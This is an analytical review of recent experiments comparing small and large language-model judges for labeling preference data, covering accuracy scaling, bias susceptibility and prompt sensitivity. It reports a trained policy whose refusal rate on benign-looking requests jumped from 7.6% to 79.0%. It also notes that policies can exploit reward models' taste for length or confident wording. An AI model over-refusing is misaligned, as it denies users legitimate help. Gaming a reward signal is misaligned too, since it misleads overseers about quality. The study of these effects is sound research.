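If small judges fail mostly on close pairs, a team could give those pairs less weight. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) first trained policies on only the 30% of labels with the largest score gaps. For the smaller of their two policies, the average result was 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all of the judge's labels and 65.7% for human labels. The best cutoff differed between datasets, so they replaced the cutoff with a weight for every pair.

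Their judge is a small reward model, which they train on human choices starting from OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the judge prefers A to B, the pair's weight is

C = 2 × (σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.5)

The DPO loss for each pair is multiplied by C, which is 0.10 for a score gap of 0.2, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3. The judge's uncertain choices therefore have little influence on the policy.

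Let p be the probability the judge assigns to its own choice, so that C = 2p − 1. If the judge is well calibrated, it is right with probability p, and weighting each pair by C weights it by the fraction of the true preference that should remain after the judge's random errors. The method also resembles training on soft labels. At the start of DPO training, when the implicit rewards are equal, the two losses have the same gradient. The soft-label gradient falls to zero once the policy's preference is as strong as the judge's, but the weighted loss keeps pushing the two responses apart.

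Afzali and colleagues measure how often a gold evaluator scores the trained policy's response above the response of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. A score of 50% means preference training brought no improvement. Comparing against the fine-tuned model avoids crediting the judge with gains from imitation, which complicate Tao and Li's results. The table compares policies trained on all the human labels with policies trained on weighted labels from a judge that was trained on 30% of the human labels.

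| Data | OPT-1.3B policy: human / weighted | Qwen2.5-7B policy: human / weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2 / 72.9 | 65.7 / 72.0 |
| Helpfulness | 70.2 / 72.7 | 58.5 / 70.8 |
| Both combined | 71.9 / 69.9 | 72.7 / 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 / 59.5 | 63.4 / 64.4 |

Weighted labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons. With 20% of the human labels, the weighted method scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for a policy trained on all of them. That difference is too small to mean much, because each result comes from a single training run and scores on different thirds of the test set typically varied by 1 to 5 points. In addition, an OPT-1.3B policy trained on human labels for the combined data scored 71.5% in one of the paper's comparisons and 64.4% in another. It is safer to conclude that the weighted labels were about as good as human labels than that they were better.

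Afzali and colleagues also reran Tao and Li's method. On the combined dialogue data, the labels from OPT-125M matched human labels on 52.1% of pairs, compared with 63.8% for their own judge. But across four OPT policies, training on these nearly random labels gave a higher average score than training on human labels (61.2% against 59.9%). On summaries, the same method averaged 50.0%, so preference training brought no improvement, while human labels averaged 55.2%.

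The 52.1% may be partly an artifact of the scoring method. One passage in the paper describes choosing the response with the higher raw probability, which would favor short responses, but another describes using Tao and Li's implicit reward. If the figure is right, a good policy score on the dialogue data is very weak evidence that the labels were accurate.

### More human labels or a larger judge

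Afzali and colleagues measured label accuracy for trained judges of four sizes, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Judge | Average | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 62.5% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.5B | 63.9% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| 3B | 64.5% | 61.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 7B | 65.7% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

Making the judge 14 times larger, from 0.5B to 7B parameters, added 3.2 points on average. Noise in the human labels hides some of the improvement. If about 75% of the dialogue labels are right, the measured gains of about 4 points on harmlessness and helpfulness correspond to true gains of 7 or 8. If the errors are random, one label from the 7B judge is worth about 1.6 labels from the 0.5B judge. But the 7B judge uses roughly 14 times as much computation per token, so the smaller judge is the better choice unless new pairs are expensive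 to produce.

Training the judge on more human labels had an effect of similar size. For OPT-125M, raising the share of human-labeled pairs from 10% to 30% increased average accuracy from 60.4% to 64.8%. On the combined dialogue data, this was an increase from about 7,000 labels to 21,000. Further labels barely changed accuracy, which was 65.6% with 40% of pairs labeled and 64.9% with 50%.

The gain from size might be larger with a different training recipe. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size across seven reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In the 2026 weak-to-strong experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama reached about 70% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, more than the 7B judge here. The pairs and filters weren't identical,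 but the comparison suggests that Afzali and colleagues' judges were not close to the best possible accuracy for their size. Afzali's team also didn't train policies on labels from the larger judges, so this comparison of sizes covers only label accuracy.

### When the pairs no longer resemble the human data

In all these results, the judges labeled pairs from the same dataset as their training examples. Afzali and colleagues also tried online DPO, in which a 3-billion-parameter policy writes new pairs as it learns and the judge labels them immediately. With their 0.5B judge and confidence weights, the policy scored 55.1% on dialogue and 46.2% on summaries. The same weighting on the original, fixed pairs gave 61.3% and 56.6%.

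When Afzali and colleagues used another reward model of about half a billion parameters for online labeling, the policy scored 85.3% on dialogue and 66.9% on summaries, so the judge's size wasn't the obstacle. They conclude that their own judge failed because the policy's new responses differed from the older ones the judge had learned to compare. The other reward model may have been trained on data closer to those responses, or its preferences may have been closer to the gold evaluator's.

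The mix of human labels mattered even when the pairs were fixed. A judge trained on 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness labels, instead of equal shares, lowered the policy's helpfulness score by 3.1 points and raised its harmlessness score by 1.1. With the proportions reversed, harmlessness fell by 4.4 points and helpfulness rose by 3.5. Confidence weights can't correct this, because a judge can assign high confidence to a preference it learned from unbalanced data.

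A little human data can therefore make up for a judge's much smaller size, provided that the pairs to be labeled resemble that data. A team with 10,000 to 20,000 suitable human labels has good reason to try a judge of half a billion parameters before paying for a much larger one. If the policy keeps producing new kinds of responses, the team will need fresh human labels on some of them or another way to strengthen the small judge, such as broader training or more computation per label.

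## Accuracy by size within one model family

Comparing models that differ in little but size is the best way to find the size at which larger judges stop helping. Google's three PaLM 2 judges nearly fit that description, but Google has not published their parameter counts. Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in many sizes with published parameter counts. Several teams have run the same judging test on some of the Qwen sizes, and two of those teams first gave every size they tested the same training.

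### Five judges trained to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges to read the titles and abstracts of two scientific papers and decide which had more citations. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time. Each judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and training on 720,341 pairs rewarded it only when the choice was right. Citation counts determined the right answer, not a person's preference between two responses. In each of the 1,000 test pairs, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

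The team trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 in this way. The steps between sizes aren't all exact doublings, so a fair comparison divides each gain by the number of doublings:

gain per doubling = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / log₂(new size / old size)

Going from 3B to 7B, for example, is 1.22 doublings, and accuracy rose by 3.8 points, or 3.1 points per doubling. The last column of the table gives the share of remaining errors that each doubling removed.

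| Step | Accuracy | Gain per doubling | Errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B to 3B | 61.9% to 72.8% | 10.9 points | 29% |
| 3B to 7B | 72.8% to 76.6% | 3.1 points | 12% |
| 7B to 14B | 76.6% to 79.9% | 3.3 points | 14% |
| 14B to 32B | 79.9% to 81.5% | 1.3 points | 7% |

The last doubling added about an eighth as many percentage points of accuracy as the first, which looks like a plateau. But it removed about a quarter as large a share of the remaining errors. Gains in points have to shrink as accuracy rises, because fewer errors remain. A doubling that always removed 10% of errors would add 4 points at 60% accuracy but only 1 point at 90%. Some errors may also be unavoidable, because citations depend partly on luck. If no judge could exceed 90% accuracy, the last doubling removed about 13% of the avoidable errors.

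Tong and colleagues used a stricter measure than ordinary label accuracy. They counted a pair as right only if the judge chose the more cited paper in both orders of presentation, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25% and one that always chose the first paper would score 0%. Under ordinary label accuracy, a judge that changes its choice when the papers swap places is right half the time. If every failure were of this kind, the smallest judge's label accuracy would be 81% and the largest judge's 91%. All the gains in percentage points would be half as large, but the percentages of errors removed would stay the same.

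The 1.6-point gain from 14B to 32B is also small enough to be chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On this test alone, accuracy might have stopped rising at 14B or might still have been rising by 3 points per doubling. The same five judges took other tests without further training, with these gains per doubling:

| Test | 1.5B to 3B | 3B to 7B | 7B to 14B | 14B to 32B |
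|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from 2025 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Peer-review scores | 4.7 | −0.2 | 7.2 | −0.5 |
| Online attention | 13.2 | 2.2 | 5.1 | −0.9 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 12.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

On peer-review scores, the 7B judge showed little or no gain over the 3B judge, but the next size up brought the largest gain in the series. Comparing only the 3B and 7B judges would therefore have wrongly suggested that size had stopped helping. Above 14B, the gains were small or negative on every test except the one with biology preprints, which had only 160 pairs. For this family and training method, there is little evidence that a judge larger than 14B is worth paying for.

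If errors are random, a label's value is proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is label accuracy. By this measure, one label from the 32B judge on the main test is worth between 1.04 and 1.11 labels from the 14B judge, depending on whether the failures were reversals or consistent mistakes, but the 32B judge needs more than twice the computation per token. Moving from 1.5B to 3B doubles the computation and makes each label worth between 1.4 and 3.7 of the smaller judge's labels.

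### How training changes the curve

Size seems to matter far more among the same models without this training. They scored 5.3%, 28.0%, 50.2%, 58.2% and 63.5%, a range of 58 points, compared with 20 points after training. The smallest model probably scored 5.3% because it chose the same position in both orders on most pairs or failed to give a usable answer, not because it preferred the less cited paper.

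Training raised accuracy by 56.6 points at 1.5B and 18.0 points at 32B. The trained 3B judge (72.8%) was more accurate than the untrained 32B model (63.5%). In the newer Qwen3 series, training raised a 4B judge from 58.1% to 77.3%, above the 69.7% of an untrained 30B model. The 30B model is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, so the 4B judge's size advantage is more in memory than in computation per label.

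Accuracy also depended on the model family. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reached only 57.9% accuracy after the same training, less than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Plotting the two families together would make accuracy appear to fall with size.

Tong and colleagues also used the 4B judge to train policies that propose research ideas. For each prompt, the policy wrote 8 ideas, the judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. There was no separate reward model. Three large models then judged which ideas would have more impact. They preferred the trained 30B policy's ideas to the original policy's for 81.5% of 200 source papers, compared with 73.0% when the untrained 4B model had been the judge. On 200 more recent papers, the figures were 83.0% and 70.5%.

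A more accurate judge of the same size therefore produced a better policy, as judged by other AI models. The team didn't train policies with judges of other sizes, so the experiment can't show whether the extra accuracy of a 14B or 32B judge would also have improved the policy.

### Size and susceptibility to bias

Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure how easily an irrelevant feature can mislead a judge. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to test this. They started with pairs that people had labeled and changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In one version, a language model rewrote the worse response to sound more confident and the better one to sound less confident. Other versions added length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting or a statement that most people preferred the worse response. For the rewritten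 pairs, a stronger model checked that the better response was still better.

The main measure is the share of a judge's correct choices that become wrong after the change. A judge that gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, and gets 16 of those 80 wrong afterwards, scores 20%. This separates susceptibility from lack of knowledge, because it excludes pairs the judge got wrong from the start.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B as two kinds of judge. Generative judges read both responses and write a verdict, as judges that label preference pairs usually do. Discriminative judges give each response a score, which makes them reward models. Accuracy rose with size for both kinds, on both the original and the altered pairs. Susceptibility to bias fell clearly with size for the generative judges, but for the reward models it was low at every size and changed little.

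The two results apply to different stages of training. Labels from a larger generative judge should pass on fewer systematic errors to the reward model. But a larger reward model may be more accurate without being harder to mislead, so a policy trained against it could still earn high scores through confident wording or extra length.

The reward models' low susceptibility came from their training data. All the judges in the size comparison had trained on examples in which the worse response had one of the misleading features. A 7B reward model trained without these examples changed 30.4% of its correct choices to wrong ones, compared with 12.2% for one trained with them. Ordinary reward models aren't trained on such examples, and the experiment didn't test whether larger ones would be less susceptible.

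Part of the improvement may come from a new bias. The 7B reward model trained with these examples was more accurate on the altered pairs (80.5%) than on the originals (75.5%). If it had only learned to ignore the added features, its accuracy should have been about equal on both. Since most of the features appeared on the worse response in both training and testing, it may have learned to penalize them. A policy trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid confident wording even where confidence is justified.

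Accuracy is a poor predictor of these problems. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Llama 3.1 family were right on 83.0% and 83.1% of the original pairs, but the added features reversed 11.4% of the first model's correct choices and 23.3% of the second's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first model's greater robustness to its larger, better-filtered preference dataset.

### Checking answers against a reference

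Small judges come closest to large ones when the task is to check an answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 untrained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and classified the solution as correct or incorrect. The questions covered mathematics, science and common sense. A program determined the true verdict by extracting the solution's final answer and comparing it with the reference, so the test used no human preferences.

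Thirteen of the judges gave 64,824 verdicts in each of two conditions, answering at once or reasoning in writing first. The other three always reason before answering, so the team tested them only in the second condition. The Qwen3 judges had these accuracies:

| Judge | Immediate verdict | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
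| 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |

With immediate verdicts, successive doublings in model size raised accuracy by 10.8, 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 points. The best judge overall was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, at 89.6%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama reached only 43.2% with immediate verdicts and 65.5% with reasoning.

These percentages make the smallest judges look better than they are, because most of the solutions were correct. On a set of school mathematics problems, the two models that wrote the solutions were right 95% and 82% of the time. A program that always answered "correct" would have scored about 89%, the same as Qwen3-0.6B scored when it gave its verdicts immediately.

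The plateau near 90% may come from the reference. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, six of the strongest judges scored between 79.2% and 79.7% after reasoning, although they ranged from 4B to 14B parameters. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense the questions require. But the judges could see the right option, so they needed little common sense to check whether the solution had chosen it.

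A more likely cause is that the program sometimes failed to find a solution's final answer and counted the solution as wrong. This would also explain why the best judges mostly erred by accepting solutions the program rejected, and why a majority vote of three judges was at most 0.06 points better than the best single judge. If so, several of the larger judges may be close to perfect at this task, and the test can't separate them.

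The size at which accuracy appears to level off can also depend on how much the judge reasons. In the older Qwen2.5 series, going from 3B to 7B left accuracy at about 77.5% when the judge gave an immediate verdict, but raised it from 76.9% to 86.6% when the judge reasoned first. With immediate verdicts, the 7B model was right on 97.5% of school mathematics solutions and 55.4% of HellaSwag items. Reasoning raised its HellaSwag accuracy to 75.7%.

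### Stability when the prompt changes

Larger judges aren't better by every measure. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when the instructions ask for the same thing in different words. One pair of instructions asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Because some judges change their verdicts even on identical prompts, the researchers also repeated each prompt unchanged. They subtracted one rate from the other:

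cost of rewording = agreement on identical prompts − agreement across wordings

The table gives results for three Qwen3 judges in the order 8B, 14B and 32B. For comparisons between two texts, the cost covers judging them in only one order.

| Task | Agreement across wordings | Cost of rewording, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | 85% / 89% / 95% | 6.0 / 4.2 / 4.4 |
| How coherent is a summary, from 1 to 5? | 56% / 58% / 70% | 16.8 / 20.4 / 27.2 |
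| Which passage is more relevant? | 87% / 93% / 95% | 3.2 / 0.4 / 3.6 |
| Which response is better? | 77% / 87% / 95% | 6.5 / 5.0 / 2.7 |

Larger judges didn't consistently lose less agreement when the prompt was reworded. On relevance the 14B judge lost the least, and on coherence the loss grew with each increase in size. But a judge that often contradicts itself on identical prompts has less agreement to lose, which makes its loss look smaller. On coherence, the 8B judge repeated its own rating only 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the 32B judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where this rate is below 90%, which excludes the two smaller judges on coherence and the 8B judge on preference.

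The middle column is more useful for a team labeling preference pairs, and its results improved with judge size on all four tasks. An equally reasonable prompt would have changed about 23% of the 8B judge's preference verdicts but only 5% of the 32B judge's. Some of the 8B judge's instability came from how it formatted its answers, since the software couldn't read 11% of them on this task.

If a judge's labels change with the wording of the prompt, the experiment's results may depend on which wording the team chose. A labeling run normally uses one prompt throughout, so the team wouldn't see which labels depended on its wording. It can find out by labeling a few hundred pairs with two versions of the prompt, though labels that stay the same can still be wrong.

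### Where size still helps

On tasks without a reference answer, accuracy keeps improving up to larger model sizes than on tasks with one. Laddha and colleagues had the same 16 judges rate 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with human experts' ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets put the summaries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The Qwen3 judges scored 0.05, 0.22, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.49 from smallest to largest. Between 1.7B and 4B, the correlation almost doubled, while accuracy at checking answers when the judges reasoned first rose by less than 2 points.

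A model that judges correctness well can still rate conversations poorly. Phi-4 was the best judge of correctness, but its ratings of 80 conversations had a correlation of only 0.22 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, which is the same size but has extra training in reasoning, reached 0.57. Small differences mean little in a sample of 80 conversations, but the gap between 0.22 and 0.57 is large.

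When judges predict which of two responses humans prefer, accuracy can rise slowly with model size across the whole range. The trained Qwen2.5 judges in Afzali and colleagues' experiment gained between 0.6 and 1.0 points per doubling in size from 0.5B to 7B, and the rate did not clearly change along the way. Accuracy did not rise sharply among the smallest models as it did on citations, perhaps because even the smallest judge had already learned most of what it could from the noisy human labels.

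Size seems to help less with estimating how much annotators disagree, which matters for soft labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested models from 8 to 671 billion parameters on predicting the majority label and the disagreement. Increasing size improved majority-label predictions more than disagreement predictions, and on one of the five datasets the larger models were significantly worse at predicting disagreement. A larger judge may therefore choose the right response more often without giving better probabilities for close pairs.

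The size beyond which a larger judge adds little accuracy varies by task. In 2023, Meta's 7B judge did worse than chance on harmlessness, yet a 4B model can now check answers against a reference almost as well as a 14B one. For that kind of checking, a team can reasonably start at about 4B. For rating quality or choosing between close responses, it should also test at least one larger model, preferably from the same generation.

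Such a test needs more pairs than teams often use. If exactly one of two judges is right on 15% of pairs, detecting a true accuracy difference of 2 percentage points with 80% probability would take about 3,000 labeled pairs. A difference too small to detect with a few thousand pairs may not justify a much larger judge, because if the errors are random, a judge that is 80% accurate can produce equally useful labels to one that is 82% accurate by labeling about 14% more pairs.

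## Choosing between a 27B and a 235B judge for an open model

A team choosing a judge often has to compare models that differ in generation and design as well as size. The developers of Apertus, a family of fully open language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, had used a judge with 235 billion parameters for one stage of training. That judge needed four computing nodes. For the next stage, in 2026, they tested whether a newer judge that fit on one node could replace it. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the test and the policies that followed, which learned from the labels through DPO, without a separate reward model.

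### Why the judge's hardware mattered

Apertus 1.5 has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 70B version first trained on about 246,000 stored pairs of responses. A pool of 24 models wrote the responses, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 rated them from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, the software averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, as in Google's direct scoring with PaLM 2 XS. It then averaged the four scores and marked the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

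Both versions also went through online DPO, so the judge had to rate new responses during training. The 8B policy's training involved 12 responses to each of 242,688 prompts, or 2.9 million in total. Rating all four qualities would have taken 11.6 million calls to the judge, and a slow judge would have slowed training. Xu and colleagues rated only helpfulness, which cut the calls by three quarters, and switched to Qwen3.6-27B as the judge.

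Even then, judging took 8 of the 24 nodes in the 8B run and 16 of the 144 in the 70B run, so the judge's share of the hardware was three times as large for the smaller policy.

The larger judge needs more nodes because its weights take up about 470 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, compared with 54 for the 27B model. But it is a mixture of experts with 22 billion active parameters, so it does slightly less computation per token than the dense 27B model. Xu and colleagues compare the judges by nodes rather than by labels per hour. If both judges run at full capacity, the smaller judge's saving per label may be much smaller than four to one.

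### What the three benchmarks test

Xu and colleagues chose between judges using three public benchmarks. One of them, *JudgeBench* (2024), consists of difficult pairs of responses in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is not, so the labels don't depend on taste. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. The Apertus team used the subset with responses from GPT-4-class models, which has 350 pairs according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026).

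Most RewardBench 2 questions have four responses, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Its categories include factuality, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Another category, "ties", has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A judge does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

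RM-Bench tests whether a judge chooses responses for their substance rather than their style. The response with the more elaborate style is the better one in its Easy pairs and the worse one in its Hard pairs.

### A newer judge with more active parameters

The comparison also included Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters. All three judges rated helpfulness only.

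| | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 235B | 35B | 27B |
| Active parameters | 22B | 3B | 27B |
| JudgeBench | 77.5 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.1 | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench 2, ties only | 76.0 | 44.0 | 87.1 |
| RM-Bench | 79.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench, Easy pairs | 88.5 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 67.9 | 69.2 | 80.9 |

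The 27B judge had the highest average on all three benchmarks, even though it was the smallest judge by total parameters. It has about a ninth of the 235B model's total parameters but 23% more active ones. The 35B model has more total parameters than the 27B model but only a ninth as many active ones, and it scored lower on every benchmark.

Active parameter counts don't fully explain the scores either. The 35B model has only 3 billion active parameters but did about as well as the 235B model on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, probably because it belongs to a newer generation. No two judges in the test come from the same generation, so the results can't separate the effect of newer training from that of active size. Comparisons within one family, such as those of the trained Qwen2.5 judges, are better evidence of the effect of size.

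The 27B judge's lead over the 235B judge on JudgeBench is probably real. The category scores work out to 286 correct pairs out of 350 for the 27B judge, 269 for the 35B judge and 263 for the 235B judge. With every pair weighted equally, the 27B judge leads the 235B judge by 6.6 points, and the 35B judge leads the 235B judge by 1.7 points. If exactly one of two judges was right on a quarter of the pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 35B judge's lead could easily be chance.

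On RewardBench 2, the 27B and 235B judges have nearly equal averages but different strengths. The 27B judge scored 11.1 points higher on ties. The 235B judge had the higher average across the other five categories, 76.1 to 74.4. Its biggest advantage was in the category that tests whether a response stays on the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute the 35B judge's low average to its poor score on ties, but that accounts for only about half of its 10.6-point deficit. The 35B judge also scored 12.4 points below the 235B judge on factuality and 10.5 points below it on staying on the subject.

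The RM-Bench results may matter most for training, because a preference for elaborate responses is a systematic error that could train a policy to add length and formatting. When the elaborate style moved from the better response to the worse one, the 235B judge's accuracy fell by 20.6 points, while the 27B judge's fell by only 4.5.

The wording of the rating prompt affected this weakness as much as the choice of judge did. When the 235B judge rated truthfulness instead of helpfulness, its score fell only 1.8 points between the Easy pairs (82.2) and the Hard ones (80.4). Its RM-Bench average rose from 79.3 to 81.6. The stored pairs used an average of four ratings, including truthfulness, so the 235B judge was probably less sensitive to style in that stage than the table suggests.

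Xu and colleagues kept helpfulness partly because truthfulness was less closely related to the other qualities. After they removed differences between prompts and between the models that wrote the responses, the correlations were still between 0.64 and 0.75, so one rating summarizes the four reasonably well. But the differences among the four can matter, as the RM-Bench results show.

### From the benchmarks to the Apertus policies

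Online DPO with the 27B judge raised the 8B policy's average across 37 benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8%. The labels were therefore useful, but Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the run with the 235B judge, so it is unknown which judge would have produced the better policy. They also didn't train reward models on either judge's labels.

During the same stage, the 8B policy's refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0% on the hard part of OR-Bench, which tests how often a model refuses requests that only look harmful. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the exact rate. The judge may have favored refusals, or the prompts and training settings may have caused the increase. Without a matching run using another judge, the cause is uncertain. The 27B judge's score of 91.8 on RewardBench 2's safety category did not predict the problem.

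The benchmarks also differ from the judge's job in training. JudgeBench uses pairs that are hard to tell apart, while Apertus training used the responses that the judge rated highest and lowest. In Yang and colleagues' simple model of judge error, such pairs are easier to order. If true quality and the judge's error have the same standard deviation, the judge correctly orders 75% of randomly chosen pairs, but about 98% of pairs made from its highest- and lowest-rated responses out of 12. If the error's standard deviation is three times as large, the figures are 60% and 77%.

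Taking the extremes therefore makes a judge's random errors less harmful, and being modestly better on difficult pairs may bring little benefit in training. But it makes systematic errors more harmful. A judge that overrates long answers will often pick one of the longest of the 12 as the best, which gives the policy a clear signal to write more.

### A high-scoring reward model that gave worse labels

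The Apertus rating prompts came from a project that had already compared judges on RewardBench 2. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, wanted to find out which responses are worth comparing when labels are expensive. They collected responses from 30 models and needed a judge to rate them. Their candidates had these scores, shown here as percentages:

| Source of ratings | Parameters | RewardBench 2 |
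|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B, 22B active | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 83.9 |

The first three are general-purpose models prompted to give ratings. The larger Qwen3 model has seven times as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B but fewer active ones, and it scored only 1.3 points higher. The 70B Llama scored lowest despite having more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B.

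How the software read the ratings made a larger difference. The score fell from 74.4 to 69.8 when the software used only the 235B judge's most probable rating instead of weighting all five ratings by their probabilities. A judge's most probable rating is usually the same for two good responses, and the probabilities help separate them.

The fourth candidate, Skywork, is a reward model that scored 9.5 points higher than the best judge with far fewer parameters. But when Melikidze and colleagues used its scores to label pairs, the fine-tuned models were significantly worse, so they chose the 235B judge.

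This result is a reason not to choose a label source by its benchmark score, but the evidence is thin. Melikidze and colleagues report it from early experiments and give no figures for the decline. They don't test possible causes or say whether reward models trained on the Skywork labels also got worse. They also report no policies trained on labels from the 32B or 70B judge, so they compare those judges only on the benchmark.

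One possible cause is that the reward model overrates a few bad responses. Those responses are likely to score highest among 30 candidates, even if the model chooses correctly in most groups of four. Another possible cause is that the reward model's preferences match the benchmark better than they match the tests of the fine-tuned models. The judge's small size alone is unlikely to be the cause, since other experiments have trained good policies on labels from much smaller judges.

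*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports trouble with a closely related reward model, an 8B Skywork model built on Qwen3, which was used to label pairs for online DPO. With prompts from UltraFeedback, three policies of about 2 to 3 billion parameters lost an average of 9 to 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks. The standard deviations across three runs were 16 to 18 points, as one would expect if one run in three collapsed and the others were roughly unchanged. The same reward model caused no such losses on harmlessness prompts. This suggests that a strong reward model can label some data unreliably, but the policies and training method differed from those of Melikidze and colleagues.

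### The cost of rating every response

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that rating all 30 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt took 600 GPU-hours, as long as generating them. Rating only two responses per prompt would take about 40 GPU-hours. They used a small model to predict which two would make an informative pair, which added about 32 GPU-hours. Rating fewer responses can therefore save more compute than using a smaller judge, although all 30 models still have to generate responses.

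Written reasoning would have slowed the 235B judge from about 12,000 samples an hour to 800. It also lowered the judge's agreement with the existing UltraFeedback preferences from 76.7% to 73.5%. After reasoning, the judge gave all of its probability to a single rating for every quality of both responses on 88% of prompts, which left many responses with equal scores. Anthropic's judge also became overconfident after arguing for an answer.

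The number of processors a judge needs also depends on how a team runs it. Melikidze and colleagues ran their experiments, including those with the older 235B model, on eight GH200 processors, while the Apertus setup had 16 across four nodes.

### Good labels for DPO can train a poor reward model

Melikidze and colleagues tested several ways of building preference pairs by training a policy and a reward model with each, all starting from the same 8B model. The table gives the policy's average gain over that model on four benchmarks after DPO, and the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2.

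| How the pairs were made | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses, labeled by the 235B judge | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The best and worst of 30, according to the 235B judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B's response always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The last method is a version of the size rule that Geng and colleagues used, and it needs no judge. It produced the best policy of the three and by far the worst reward model. Most of the policy's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat test in which a language model picks the better response. The gap between the reward models is much larger than the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant.

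They suggest that the pairs lacked variety, since all of them came from the same two models. A reward model can learn to tell the 32B model's writing from the 0.6B model's without learning much about quality in general. A policy may still benefit from moving towards the larger model's responses.

The methods differ in their responses as well as their labels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a better judge. It does show that pairs that work well for DPO may not train a good reward model. This is a reason for caution about the Apertus judge, whose labels were used only to train policies, not reward models.

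### Five judges for Tülu 3

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the judge's effect on the policy. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the open model whose recipe Geng and colleagues later adapted, compares five judges to choose one for the model's preference data. Each judge labeled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and a policy was trained with DPO on each judge's labels. The table gives each policy's average over 12 benchmarks and its score on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of chat responses more directly.

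| Judge | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 |

Only the two Llama judges have published sizes, and the larger did better by 0.6 points on average and 2.9 on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o mini, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-4o, gave results close to GPT-4o's. The developers chose GPT-4o, citing its ease of use, lower cost per request and fast processing of large batches.

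The differences between the judges' averages could all be due to chance. Melikidze and colleagues, who started from a Tülu 3 model, found that the four-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across DPO runs with different random seeds. With that much noise, five equally good judges would typically produce averages spread over about 0.7 points, as in the table. An average over 12 benchmarks may vary less, so there could still be a small real difference between the judges.

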